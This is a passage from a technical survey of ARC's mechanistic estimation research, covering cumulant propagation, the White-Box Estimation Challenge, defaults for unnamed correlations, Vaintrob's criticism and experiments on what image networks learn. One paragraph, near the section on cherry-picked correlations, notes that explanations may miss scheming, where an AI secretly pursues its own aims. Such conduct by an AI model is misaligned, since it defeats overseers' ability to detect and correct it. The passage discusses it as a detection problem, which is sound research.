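Each order takes much more computation than the one before. A layer of 256 units has 32,896 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order cumulants. Cumulant propagation therefore stops at some maximum order K and treats the higher cumulants as zero, with a few exceptions.

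Tracking only low-order cumulants is reasonable when the weights are random and the layers are wide. Each weighted sum then has many weakly dependent terms, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. In a layer of n units, third cumulants of three different units are typically of order 1/n, which is smaller than the covariances by a factor of √n, and each further order is smaller by the same factor. Cumulants in which every unit appears an even number of times, such as variances, are larger than this rule suggests. Wu and colleagues handle these cases separately. When they stopped doing so, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

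### Wide random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues compared cumulant propagation with sampling on networks with random Gaussian weights and independent Gaussian inputs. For each test they drew a new network and gave its weights to the algorithm, which had to estimate that network's average output over all inputs.

Sampling with N inputs has a squared error of about 1/N, in units of the output's variance, and each input requires about n² operations per layer. Reaching a squared error of 1/n^K therefore takes about n^(K+2) operations. Cumulant propagation up to order K reaches the same error in about n^(K+1) operations, or n^K from the third order up if it stores the cumulants in factorised form. These figures imply that the factorised version is faster than sampling by a factor of n², but the paper's theorem guarantees only a factor of n, because K must be a whole number and a target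 slightly below 1/n^(K−1) already requires order K. The theorem covers any fixed number of layers and target squared errors from order 1/n² down to some fixed power of 1/n. Its proof requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the authors expect it to extend to general ones.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations with two hidden layers, and by a factor of around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling once the maximum order reached 4. In narrow networks, adding higher orders could make the estimates worse. The factorised versions also compare less favourably in running time than in operations, because the code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the work, which it performs inefficiently.

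The approximation gets less accurate with depth because each layer's error feeds into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly follow this curve. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth.

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge tested this weakness on a larger scale. ARC launched it in 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, and acknowledged in the announcement that its methods break down as depth grows. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average outputs within a fixed number of operations, using any method, including sampling. AIcrowd kept the inputs independent and Gaussian.

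The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, gives some reasons. One team found that an error in a layer's estimated mean passes to the next layer at almost full strength, so errors accumulate over all 32 layers. The gain from the third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and the leaders had published nothing.

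For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. At this size, the third-order method of Wu and colleagues would have used 3.7 times the permitted computation. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a version that uses about a quarter of the limit and scores about 200 times better than sampling on the contest's measure, which combines error and computation. These results come from the public leaderboard in September 2026, before the final evaluation on new networks.

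Part of the saving came from an unexpected regularity in the fourth-order statistics. Replacing a large block of them in each layer with the covariances multiplied by a single number roughly halved the error without extra computation. The third-order cumulants were harder to simplify. Keeping only those in which a unit appears more than once made the error about 45 times larger. Measurement was needed to find which groups of correlations could be described so briefly.

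### Rare events and training

ARC is most interested in failures too rare for sampling to find. To imitate such a failure, Wu and colleagues replaced the network's last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if the final sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and third-order cumulant propagation used about as many operations as sampling with 5,695 inputs.

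Sampling is almost useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, because it usually finds no examples. Below that point, its error is worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, where no method did much better than guessing zero.

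One of the alternatives used samples to estimate only the mean and variance of the final sum, then computed the probability from the matching Gaussian. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Gaussian estimates for edge filters on photographs fail for the same reason.

A mechanistic estimate can also guide training, because it shows how the average output would change if the weights changed. Wu and colleagues used covariance propagation for distillation, training a "student" network to imitate a random "teacher". The teacher's hidden layers had 16 units and the student's had 8. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which estimates the error from a small random batch of inputs at each step.

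They suggest two explanations. The first is that their algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. The second is that the two kinds of error accumulate differently. Estimates from random batches of inputs are too high at some steps and too low at others, so their errors partly cancel over many steps. Mechanistic estimates don't have this randomness and can be wrong in the same direction at every step.

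### The matching sampling principle

The results for random networks are a special case of a much broader conjecture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls it the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, such as MLPs of a given size, and let θ be the weights of one particular network. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that works for all θ, provided it receives a suitable explanation π of the network. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than θ itself. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

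- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

Nothing so far prevents the explanation from containing the answer. ARC rules this out by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. After the explanation is fixed, a context is chosen at random, and the estimator must estimate the average over x for that context. It is judged by its average error over contexts. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context.

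The third condition has no formal definition. ARC illustrates it with a network that takes n bits and outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that an estimator tries. If the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, a mechanistic estimator should estimate the average as 100/2^n, counting the hundred observed outputs and adding nothing for the remaining inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, because it treats the hundred inputs as typical.

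ARC argues that an estimator under this restriction could always keep up with sampling, because any discrepancy too large for chance must have a cause. Suppose a naive estimate predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs. The cause may be that several gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can list the resulting correlations. Or it may be that only the first 10 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, because the estimator can check all 1,024 cases itself.

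The length limit restricts how many correlations an explanation can include. One layer of 256 units has 65,536 weights, so a list of all 32,896 variances and covariances is short enough. A full list of third-order cumulants is about 43 times as long as the weights, and the ratio grows in proportion to width. For random networks this doesn't matter, because the estimator can calculate the cumulants from the weights and needs no explanation. For trained networks, an explanation would have to include only some of the cumulants.

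Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, so an algorithm can no longer safely track only low-order ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track, and updating this advice after each training step. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. ARC has the base case only for wide networks and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

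The principle would be of little use if nobody could find the right explanation. ARC therefore also states a version in which finding the explanation may take at most a constant factor longer than training the network. Its most developed work on training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on that problem but no complete solution.

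### Correlated inputs

Everything so far except the two-input example assumes independent inputs, but covariance propagation can start from any covariance matrix Σ. The linear step WΣWᵀ takes the same amount of computation either way. In the distillation experiment, Wu and colleagues fed two copies of the same input to the combined teacher and student, so the starting matrix had a correlation of 1 between each input and its copy. However, correlated inputs make the first layer's units more strongly correlated with one another, and the approximations rely on those correlations being small.

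Suppose a unit's weights are independent with mean 0 and variance c/n, where n is the number of inputs and c a constant. Write wᵢ for the weights of unit i. The covariance of two units is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ. Over random choices of weights its average is 0, and its average square is (c/n)² × tr Σ², where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The variance of one unit averages (c/n) × tr Σ. Dividing the average squared covariance by the square of this variance gives the typical squared correlation:

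tr Σ² / (tr Σ)² = 1/r, where r = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

The typical correlation is therefore about 1/√r. The approximation is good when r is large, because the variances of individual units then stay close to their average. For independent inputs of equal variance, r equals n and the correlation is 1/√n, as before.

The number r is the effective number of input directions. If the inputs vary equally in m independent directions and not at all in the others, then r = m. In the distillation experiment, the combined network has 32 inputs, but 16 are copies of the others, so r is 16. For inputs of equal variance, the formula becomes r = n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between two different inputs. Therefore r can't exceed 1/q, however many inputs there are.

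The 100 pixels with pairwise correlations of 0.5 have q = 0.25, which gives r = 3.9. A million such pixels would have r = 4. When r is this small, 1/√r only roughly estimates the correlations between random units. It gives about 0.5, while a direct calculation for 100 pixels gives about 0.35. If the 100 pixels were independent, the correlations would be about 0.1.

Real photographs are less extreme, because their correlations fall with distance. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on their separation, and border effects are ignored, r is the square of the total power in the spectrum divided by the sum of the squared powers of the individual waves. With the power-law spectrum that Ruderman and Bialek measured, and with overall brightness removed, an image of 32 × 32 pixels has an r of about 110. The typical correlation between random first-layer units is then about 0.1 instead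 of 0.03. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about a thousand times as many pixels, but its r is only about nine times as large, because higher resolution adds mostly fine detail, which contains little of the variance.

The effect fades only gradually with depth. A ReLU reduces a weak correlation between two units with mean 0 to about 73% of its value. If the first hidden layer is very wide, the r of its outputs is therefore about 1.9 times that of the inputs, or roughly 200 for the small images.

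These calculations suggest that cumulant propagation would be less accurate on correlated inputs, but Wu and colleagues do not prove this. Their squared error of 1/n^K depends on each successive order of cumulants being smaller by a factor of √n. If the factor is only √r after the first layer, the error might be closer to 1/r^K. For the small images and K = 3, that would be several hundred times larger than for 1,024 independent inputs. It might still compare well with sampling, whose error does not depend on n or r. Trained first layers remove some of the correlation between pixels, so they could behave quite differently from random ones.

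A related problem on ARC's list was still open in 2025. Given k random vectors, the problem is to estimate how likely a random direction x is to have a non-negative product with all of them. ARC has a mechanistic method that competes with sampling when the vectors have no preferred direction, but not when they come from a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ. If that Gaussian has mean 0, each vector can be written as Σ^(1/2)g, where g has no preferred direction, and its product with x equals the product of g with Σ^(1/2)x. The problem is therefore the same as one where the vectors have no preferred direction and the inputs have covariance Σ. ARC believes it has solved the case in which one direction has a different variance from all the others, which resembles pixels with a single common shade.

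Means and covariances fully describe an input distribution only if it is Gaussian. Photographs also have third and higher cumulants, and greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels have 179 million of the third order alone. No formula gives these cumulants, so they would have to be estimated from examples. Wu and colleagues name input distributions available only through examples as a key open challenge, and the White-Box Estimation Challenge did not address it. Any list of correlations that an estimate starts from will omit most of the correlations in such inputs.

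## What to assume about correlations left unnamed

When we explain a network, we can name only some of the correlations among its units, but an estimate usually depends on all of them. For example, the variance of a sum of 256 units depends on 32,640 covariances between different units. If we name 1,000 of them, we have to assume something about the other 31,640.

The simplest default is zero-filling, which sets every unnamed covariance to zero. It applies the presumption of independence to each pair separately, and cumulant propagation treats the statistics it does not track the same way. The alternative is maximum entropy, which chooses the most unpredictable distribution that has the named correlations, where entropy measures unpredictability. Both defaults treat the variables as independent if an explanation names no correlations, but they can give very different results once it names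 a few.

### An average square below zero

Christiano and colleagues show the trouble with three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so call it c. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2c = −1.2 + 2c.

Zero-filling estimates this average at −1.2, although an average of squares is never negative. Zero is an impossible value for c, even though it looks like a neutral guess. X and Z both correlate so strongly with Y that they must also correlate with each other, and c has to lie between 0.62 and 1. In general, if the two named correlations are a and b, the third can be zero only when a² + b² is at most 1. For example, it can be zero when both are 0.7 but not when both are 0.75.

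Maximizing entropy always gives a possible value for c. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, and its entropy increases with the matrix's determinant. Here the determinant is 0.19² − (c − 0.81)², which is largest at c = 0.81, and the average square is then 0.42.

Choosing 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, amounts to presuming that X and Z are independent given Y. For other variances, the rule is Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y). This is again Tao's "advanced heuristic", with Y as the known connection. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess here, partly because other approaches to the problem also lead to it.

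A cruder repair would replace any negative estimate of a square with 0. They reject this because it throws away the information behind the estimate. An average of exactly 0 would also mean that X − 2Y + Z is always zero, and there is no evidence for that. The replacement also breaks linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2.

### Rows, trees and grids

The same thing happens along a row of pixels. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with its neighbours, and the explanation names only these correlations. A unit that detects fine stripes might compute y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. Zero-filling gives this a variance of 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. Maximum entropy gives pixels k places apart a covariance of 0.9^k, so the variance is about 1.06. The gap is wider for longer rows. Zero-filling also gives a lower variance than maximum entropy for a unit that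 adds up the pixels.

| What the unit does | Variance if independent | With zero-filling | With maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates signs over 5 pixels | 5 | −2.2 | 1.06 |
| Adds 5 pixels | 5 | 12.2 | 21.3 |
| Alternates signs over 100 pixels | 100 | −78.2 | 5.8 |
| Adds 100 pixels | 100 | 278 | 1,720 |

The 0.9^k rule gives correlations that are possible but wrong for photographs. At a distance of 10 pixels it gives 0.35, whereas Chowers and Weiss measured more than 0.5. The rule makes correlations fall exponentially with distance, but in photographs they fall roughly as a power of distance. An explanation that names only the correlations between neighbouring pixels therefore misses much of the long-range dependence under either default.

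On a row of pixels, maximum entropy also takes little computation, because the work grows in proportion to the row's length. An algorithm can go through the pixels one at a time and keep two numbers, the variance of the sum so far and the covariance of that sum with the latest pixel. Earlier pixels affect the next one only through the latest, so multiplying the covariance by 0.9 gives the sum's covariance with the next pixel. For the five-pixel unit, the variance goes from 1 to 0.2, 1.02, 0.382 and then 1.056.

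The method also works when the correlations named in an explanation form a tree, with each correlation drawn as a line between two variables. Exactly one path then joins any two variables, and the correlation between them is the product of the correlations along that path. Christiano and colleagues report that computing the variance of any weighted sum still takes only linear time. They did not know whether the method generalises further.

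Unnamed correlations are harder to fill in on a grid because a grid has loops. Take four pixels in a square, with a correlation of 0.9 along each side. Two paths connect opposite corners. One path alone would give a correlation of 0.81, and adding the two gives 1.62, which is impossible. Maximising the determinant of the correlation matrix gives c² + c = 1.62, where c is the correlation between opposite corners, so c is about 0.87. In a larger grid, every unnamed covariance depends on many others, and an algorithm has to solve for all of them together.

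Going through the grid row by row doesn't avoid this. On a single row, one pixel separates the part already covered from the rest, but on a grid this boundary is a whole row of pixels. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, the algorithm would have to keep the covariances among 1,024 pixels, about half a million numbers, most of them unnamed. If every variable has named correlations with many others, almost all variables end up on the boundary.

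How much this matters depends on the purpose. An estimator can always calculate every covariance in polynomial time, and Christiano and colleagues expect that to satisfy some readers. But the reason for naming only a few correlations was to avoid calculating them all.

### Where maximum entropy fails

Beyond covariances, the remedy itself can break down. Christiano and colleagues consider a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100. The explanation does not name the sixth cumulant, κ₆. The partition formula gives E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,515 + κ₆. If κ₆ is set to zero, then

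E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103 for E[X⁴], but the contradiction is the same. For every such square to have a non-negative average, κ₆ must be at least 9,094.

Maximum entropy cannot supply a value, because no distribution with these cumulants has the greatest entropy. Suppose X is Gaussian except for one time in a million, when it is close to 100 or −100. These rare values contribute 100⁴/1,000,000 = 100 to the average of X⁴, which accounts for the whole fourth cumulant, but they add only 0.01 to the variance. Values near ±1,000 that occur one time in ten billion contribute the same amount to the average of X⁴ and leave X even closer to a Gaussian. As the rare values become rarer and larger, the entropy approaches that of a Gaussian with variance 1 but never reaches it, because no other distribution with that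 variance has as much entropy, and the Gaussian's fourth cumulant is 0. Meanwhile, the rare values' contribution to E[X⁶] grows without limit, from a million in the first example to a hundred million in the second and beyond.

The construction works for any positive fourth cumulant (a kurtosis above 3), not only for one as extreme as 100. The outputs of edge filters on photographs have such a kurtosis, so an explanation that names their fourth cumulant runs into this problem. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so real outputs are bounded and a maximum-entropy distribution exists. But it describes the outputs badly, because it is nearly Gaussian with a few values close to the largest possible, while real outputs have a smooth, heavy tail.

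Zero-filling handles mildly heavy tails better. A Laplace distribution with variance 1 has a fourth cumulant of 3 and a sixth cumulant of 30. Setting the sixth to zero gives E[X⁶] = 60, which is possible but below the true value of 90. Zero-filling implies a negative average for a squared quantity only when the kurtosis exceeds about 12.6. But by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, only the Gaussian has cumulants that are all zero beyond some order, so zero-filling must produce impossible moments at some higher power of X.

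In the wide random networks that Wu and colleagues study, setting certain cumulants to zero causes little error because those cumulants are small. They are not guaranteed to be small when the inputs are photographs. High powers of X depend mostly on its largest values, so errors in high-order statistics most affect estimates of rare, large outputs, including the rare failures that ARC hopes to predict.

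Suppose an explanation gives the joint distribution of every set of five variables out of six, but not the cumulant of all six. A maximum-entropy distribution consistent with this information exists, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate its prediction in polynomial time.

### Combining arguments without contradiction

All of these negative estimates of squares violate respect for proofs, one of the six properties of a good estimator. A one-line proof shows that a square is not negative, but the estimate is made without using that proof. According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has the other five properties. They suspect that the impossible probabilities it gives for logic circuits have the same cause.

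Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), contains an estimator for logic circuits that does respect proofs. It collects the constraints that the proofs place on the circuits' probabilities and uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy all of them. But uninformative arguments can change its estimates, which a good estimator should not allow.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* looks at how to merge arguments that each cover part of a calculation. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, the average product is a sum over all the ways of pairing them off. With four variables,

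E[ABCD] = Cov(A, B)Cov(C, D) + Cov(A, C)Cov(B, D) + Cov(A, D)Cov(B, C).

With many variables, the sum is far too long to compute in full, but an argument can compute part of it. Merging two such arguments by linear regression requires counting the pairings they share. The paper proves that this counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula. It also gives a sampling method that merges the arguments approximately, but this can take exponentially long when they overlap almost completely.

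A second test was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. Three presumptions of independence give three simple estimates, which regression easily combines. The combined estimate is sometimes negative for matrices without negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. A natural alternative for such matrices multiplies the row-based and column-based estimates and divides by the cruder third one. This estimate is never negative, but its errors do not average to zero as the regression's do.

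The paper then describes a different approach, which fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values, layer by layer. The average of a square is never negative under a probability distribution, so estimates calculated this way avoid that contradiction. The default for unnamed correlations then depends on the family of distributions used. Gaussians are the simplest choice, but the paper describes them as far too limited to explain arbitrary behaviour. It leaves open which richer family to use and how to train the distributions so that they agree between consecutive layers.

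### Cherry-picked correlations

Even with a coherent default, an explanation that names only true correlations can mislead if someone chooses which ones to include. Take 256 units from a wide random network, each with variance 1. Their correlations average about 0.05 in size, but half are negative, so they mostly cancel and the variance of the units' sum is close to 256. If an explanation names only the 16,320 positive correlations and the rest are filled in as zero, the estimated variance is about 1,900, roughly seven times the true value. If it names only the negative ones, the estimate is about −1,400, which is impossible for a variance.

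Maximum entropy would avoid the negative variance, but it makes the first error worse. In the three-variable example, it implied a positive correlation, given two others. Here it would likewise make most of the unnamed correlations positive, which would raise the estimate above 1,900.

Christiano and colleagues examine several possible solutions, using sums whose terms can be found only by computing them one at a time. Waiting for more arguments is not enough. For example, if each f(x) is randomly +1 or −1 and s lies between 1/2 and 1, the infinite sum of f(x)/x^s is finite with probability 1, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by presenting more positive terms, however many terms the estimator has already been given.

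Letting two opponents take turns doesn't fix this either. If f(x) is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, it still averages zero. But each term from the side arguing for a high value adds 2 (before dividing by x^s), while each term from the other side subtracts only 1, so the estimate grows without limit. Proving that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 doesn't guarantee that the estimate converges. Christiano and colleagues construct a bounded quantity whose estimate someone can drive back and forth between those limits forever.

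An estimator could correct for the selection of arguments if it were given information about how they were selected. Someone who knows that an argument is the strongest available for a high value can infer that no stronger one was found. Christiano and colleagues' estimators make no assumptions about selection, so they cannot use this inference. The paper suggests that the failure to converge may affect only badly behaved quantities, but concedes that the whole project would be in question if it affected all quantities.

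*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes surprise accounting, a method the Alignment Research Center introduced for scoring explanations, as a protection against cherry-picked explanations. The method penalizes an explanation for each computation it presents, so a list of 16,320 hand-picked correlations would receive a large penalty. This favours short explanations during a search, but a cherry-picked explanation still misleads an estimator that receives one.

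A search done in good faith can also leave out correlations that matter. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises this problem for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Training already directs a network's limited capacity to whatever improves its performance. An explanation would have to cover scheming even when it has no effect on performance, without using capacity on everything else that has no effect. The commenter saw no way to do this. If a correlation matters only in a rare failure, nothing leads a search guided by ordinary behaviour to name it, and the estimate then depends entirely on the default.

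### Vaintrob's criticism and partial retraction

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob objected to the programme at a more basic level. He spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and became convinced that statistical and logical reasoning do not merge into a single formalism. He argued that the presumption of independence and maximum entropy belong to statistics, while chains of deduction belong to logic. In his view, examples such as the twin primes involve both without showing that one theory covers them, just as DNA involves chemistry and information without showing that the two have a joint theory. He accused ARC of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, promoting an ambitious claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged.

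One of his examples concerns divisibility. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6, and multiplying these suggests a probability of 1/24 for both. The true probability is 1/12, because both properties require the number to be even. Among even numbers, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, and multiplying them gives the correct result. But proving this is equivalent to proving that a number is divisible by both 4 and 6 exactly when it is divisible by 12, which already gives the answer without the statistical step.

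Vaintrob later withdrew his blanket rejection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He was persuaded by the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a very surprising property of a circuit has a reason in the circuit's structure. Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits, outputs five, and never outputs 00000. A random function has less than a 1 in 10^14,000 chance of doing this, but the circuit may do it because its last output bit is always 1. Another circuit may always output 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the primes, and the hypothesis holds in all of them. A full account of the possible reasons would need both proofs and statistical models of the parts that look random. He now considers the search for such accounts a real problem, distinct from ordinary statistics.

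He still thinks a fully general version of the principle will almost certainly fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. He also thinks the twin primes are a misleading introduction to the subject, and that ARC has not yet produced results exciting enough to show that the field is productive. He would prefer more work on particular systems and less on universal questions.

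He correctly identified the formalism's weak point in his original criticism. In the example with X, Y and Z, the statistics are the named correlations and the logic is the proof that squares are not negative. Setting the unnamed correlations to zero fails to reconcile the two, but maximum entropy does reconcile them here, so statistics and logic are not as separate as he first claimed. The divisibility example also favours his case, because the proof is so short. Nobody has a proof for SHA-256, and an estimate that presumes independence is the best anyone can offer.

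The retraction establishes less than it might seem to, because the no-coincidence principle is unproved and implies only that reasons exist, not that a single estimator could weigh all of them consistently. The results of Wu and colleagues on random networks do not depend on whether such an estimator exists, because their method never has to accept an arbitrary proof. A trained network that processes photographs is a harder case, since its explanation would have to combine many kinds of facts and rely on the default assumption for most correlations.

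## How much of a network's behaviour simple correlations account for

Suppose an explanation gives only the mean of every pixel and the covariance of every pair of pixels for each class of images. Setting the higher cumulants to zero makes each class Gaussian, and so does maximizing entropy, so the two defaults agree here. We can draw artificial images from these Gaussians and run a network on them. If the network behaves as it does on real images, the means and covariances account for its behaviour.

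Several groups have done experiments of this kind since 2022. Experiments on photographs support the claim that low-order statistics, meaning means and covariances, predict what a network does early in training, but contradict the claim that these statistics are enough to predict what it does once training has finished.

### Training on statistics instead of images

In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) trained small networks using only the mean and covariance matrix of each class, not the images themselves. They passed these through the layers, much as covariance propagation does, to get the mean and covariance of the outputs. These are enough to calculate the average squared error for each class, which is the total variance of the outputs plus the squared distance between the mean output and its target. They adjusted the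 weights to reduce this error and then tested the networks on real images.

A network can separate two classes in this way even if their means are the same. Suppose two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 0.3, and their covariance is 0.25 in the first class and −0.25 in the second. If a unit computes z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the variance of z is 0.55 in the first class and 0.05 in the second. For images, Fischer and colleagues used the activation function φ(z) = z + z²/2, whose average is half the variance of z when z has mean 0. The unit's average output is therefore 0.275 for the first class and 0.025 for the second, and later layers can use this difference.

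The main test used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 units. After ordinary training on real digits, they classified about 94% of the test images correctly. Training on artificial digits drawn from each class's Gaussian lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and training on the statistics alone lowered it by 3.3. Most of the drop therefore came from ignoring the higher cumulants of the images. Treating the inner layers as Gaussian accounted for the other 0.9 points.

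On CIFAR-10, networks trained on means and covariances reached 37.6% accuracy, against 34.8% for networks trained on the images. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the statistics did better because they came from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training used batches of 100. Both figures are low for a task with ten classes, and convolutional networks do far better. They conclude that fully connected networks with so many inputs use little besides means and covariances, but this conclusion doesn't cover networks that use more.

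They also built a two-input task whose two classes differ in their third cumulants but not in their means or covariances. Ordinary training reached about 96% accuracy, while training on means and covariances stayed at chance, 50%. Including the third cumulants in the first layer closed most of the gap. If z has mean 0 and third cumulant κ₃, the variance of z + z²/2 includes a term equal to κ₃. The classes therefore have different variances after the first layer, and the next layer can turn this into a difference in means. Means and covariances can then suffice for the inner layers, as long as the first layer includes the third cumulants. Listing the third cumulants is easy for two inputs, but a full list for MNIST would have about 81 million entries per class.

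Even the variances and covariances for the ten classes of MNIST digits add up to about 3 million numbers, roughly 30 to 40 times the number of weights in these networks. Splitting the images by class also uses information about a hidden cause, the digit, which affects every pixel.

These experiments measure how much a network can learn from means and covariances. A network trained on real images may also have learned to use other statistics, so predicting its behaviour from these alone is a different test. Fischer and colleagues made such predictions for an artificial task whose inputs came from a mixture of four Gaussians. The predicted outputs agreed well with the actual ones, though less well after training and in deeper networks.

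### What networks learn first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained ResNet18, a standard deep network for images, on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial versions of it, which they called clones. Each run began from the same weights, and they tested every network on real CIFAR-10 images throughout training. For a while, networks trained on a clone were as accurate as the network trained on real photographs.

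| Source of the training images | What the images share with CIFAR-10 | Training steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| A diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian images look nothing like photographs, yet for the first 50 steps they were just as good for training. Those steps, at 128 images each, covered about an eighth of one pass through the data, and training lasted 200 passes.

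The same order appeared in four other architectures, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Refinetti and colleagues also tested whether the order depended on random starting weights, which make the units' weighted sums close to Gaussian. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so its weights were large and strongly correlated. This network learned faster but in the same order.

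The order in which a network learns these statistics can be derived mathematically for a single unit that separates two classes. The unit's weights first point along the difference between the class means, then adjust to the covariances, and finally to the fourth-order cumulants. The unit uses more of the statistics to place the boundary between the classes as training continues, but the boundary is always a straight line, so the function it computes doesn't become more complicated.

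The networks trained on the two more realistic clones stayed equally accurate long after the network trained on Gaussian images had fallen behind. The third and fourth cumulants of these clones probably differ, so Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of the higher-order statistics matters at that stage. An explanation might therefore need to name only a small fraction of the higher-order correlations.

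Another experiment, on hidden causes, merged the ten classes into two, roughly animals and vehicles. It compared a clone with one Gaussian for each merged class to a clone with one for each original class. For a small convolutional network, training on either clone matched training on the real images for the same number of steps. The more detailed clone gave better accuracy only later.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones at many points during training. This is closer to what a heuristic estimate has to predict. They used five image collections and three modern architectures.

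One test used pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, edited as little as possible so that their means and covariances matched those of another class, such as birds. If a network relies on low-order statistics, it should classify the edited aeroplanes as birds. On CIFAR-10, every network did this at well above the chance rate of 10% at some stage of training. The rate peaked at over 40% for one architecture, after about 1,000 steps.

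Another test used artificial images sampled from maximum-entropy distributions that matched either the distribution of each pixel in real images or the means and covariances of the pixels. During training, accuracy on the images with independent pixels peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on the images with matching covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. Network size made little difference.

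*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that networks trained to remove noise from images also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. The reason for this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these happen to be the ones low-order statistics describe. If so, networks could learn a rare pairwise correlation later than a common pattern among many pixels.

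### What trained networks use

The networks of Belrose and colleagues relied on low-order statistics for only part of their training. By the end, after about 65,000 steps, their accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below 10%. An estimate based on means and covariances averages over such images, so it would predict that these networks do worse than guessing, even though they had become good at classifying real photographs.

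Covariances are clearly not enough to estimate a trained network's accuracy on photographs. The network may still need them in combination with edges and other structure that the Gaussian images lack.

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, were exceptions. Accuracy on their artificial images hardly fell, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic pictures for these collections. Artificial MNIST digits are easy to read, while artificial CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable. Fischer and colleagues' good results on MNIST therefore come from one of the easiest cases, and their other image test used networks that had learned little.

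Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, asked whether networks can learn without any low-order information. They edited three image datasets so that every class had the same mean and, in some versions, nearly or exactly the same covariances. Removing the differences in means slowed learning in every architecture, and making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 units didn't make up for the slowdown.

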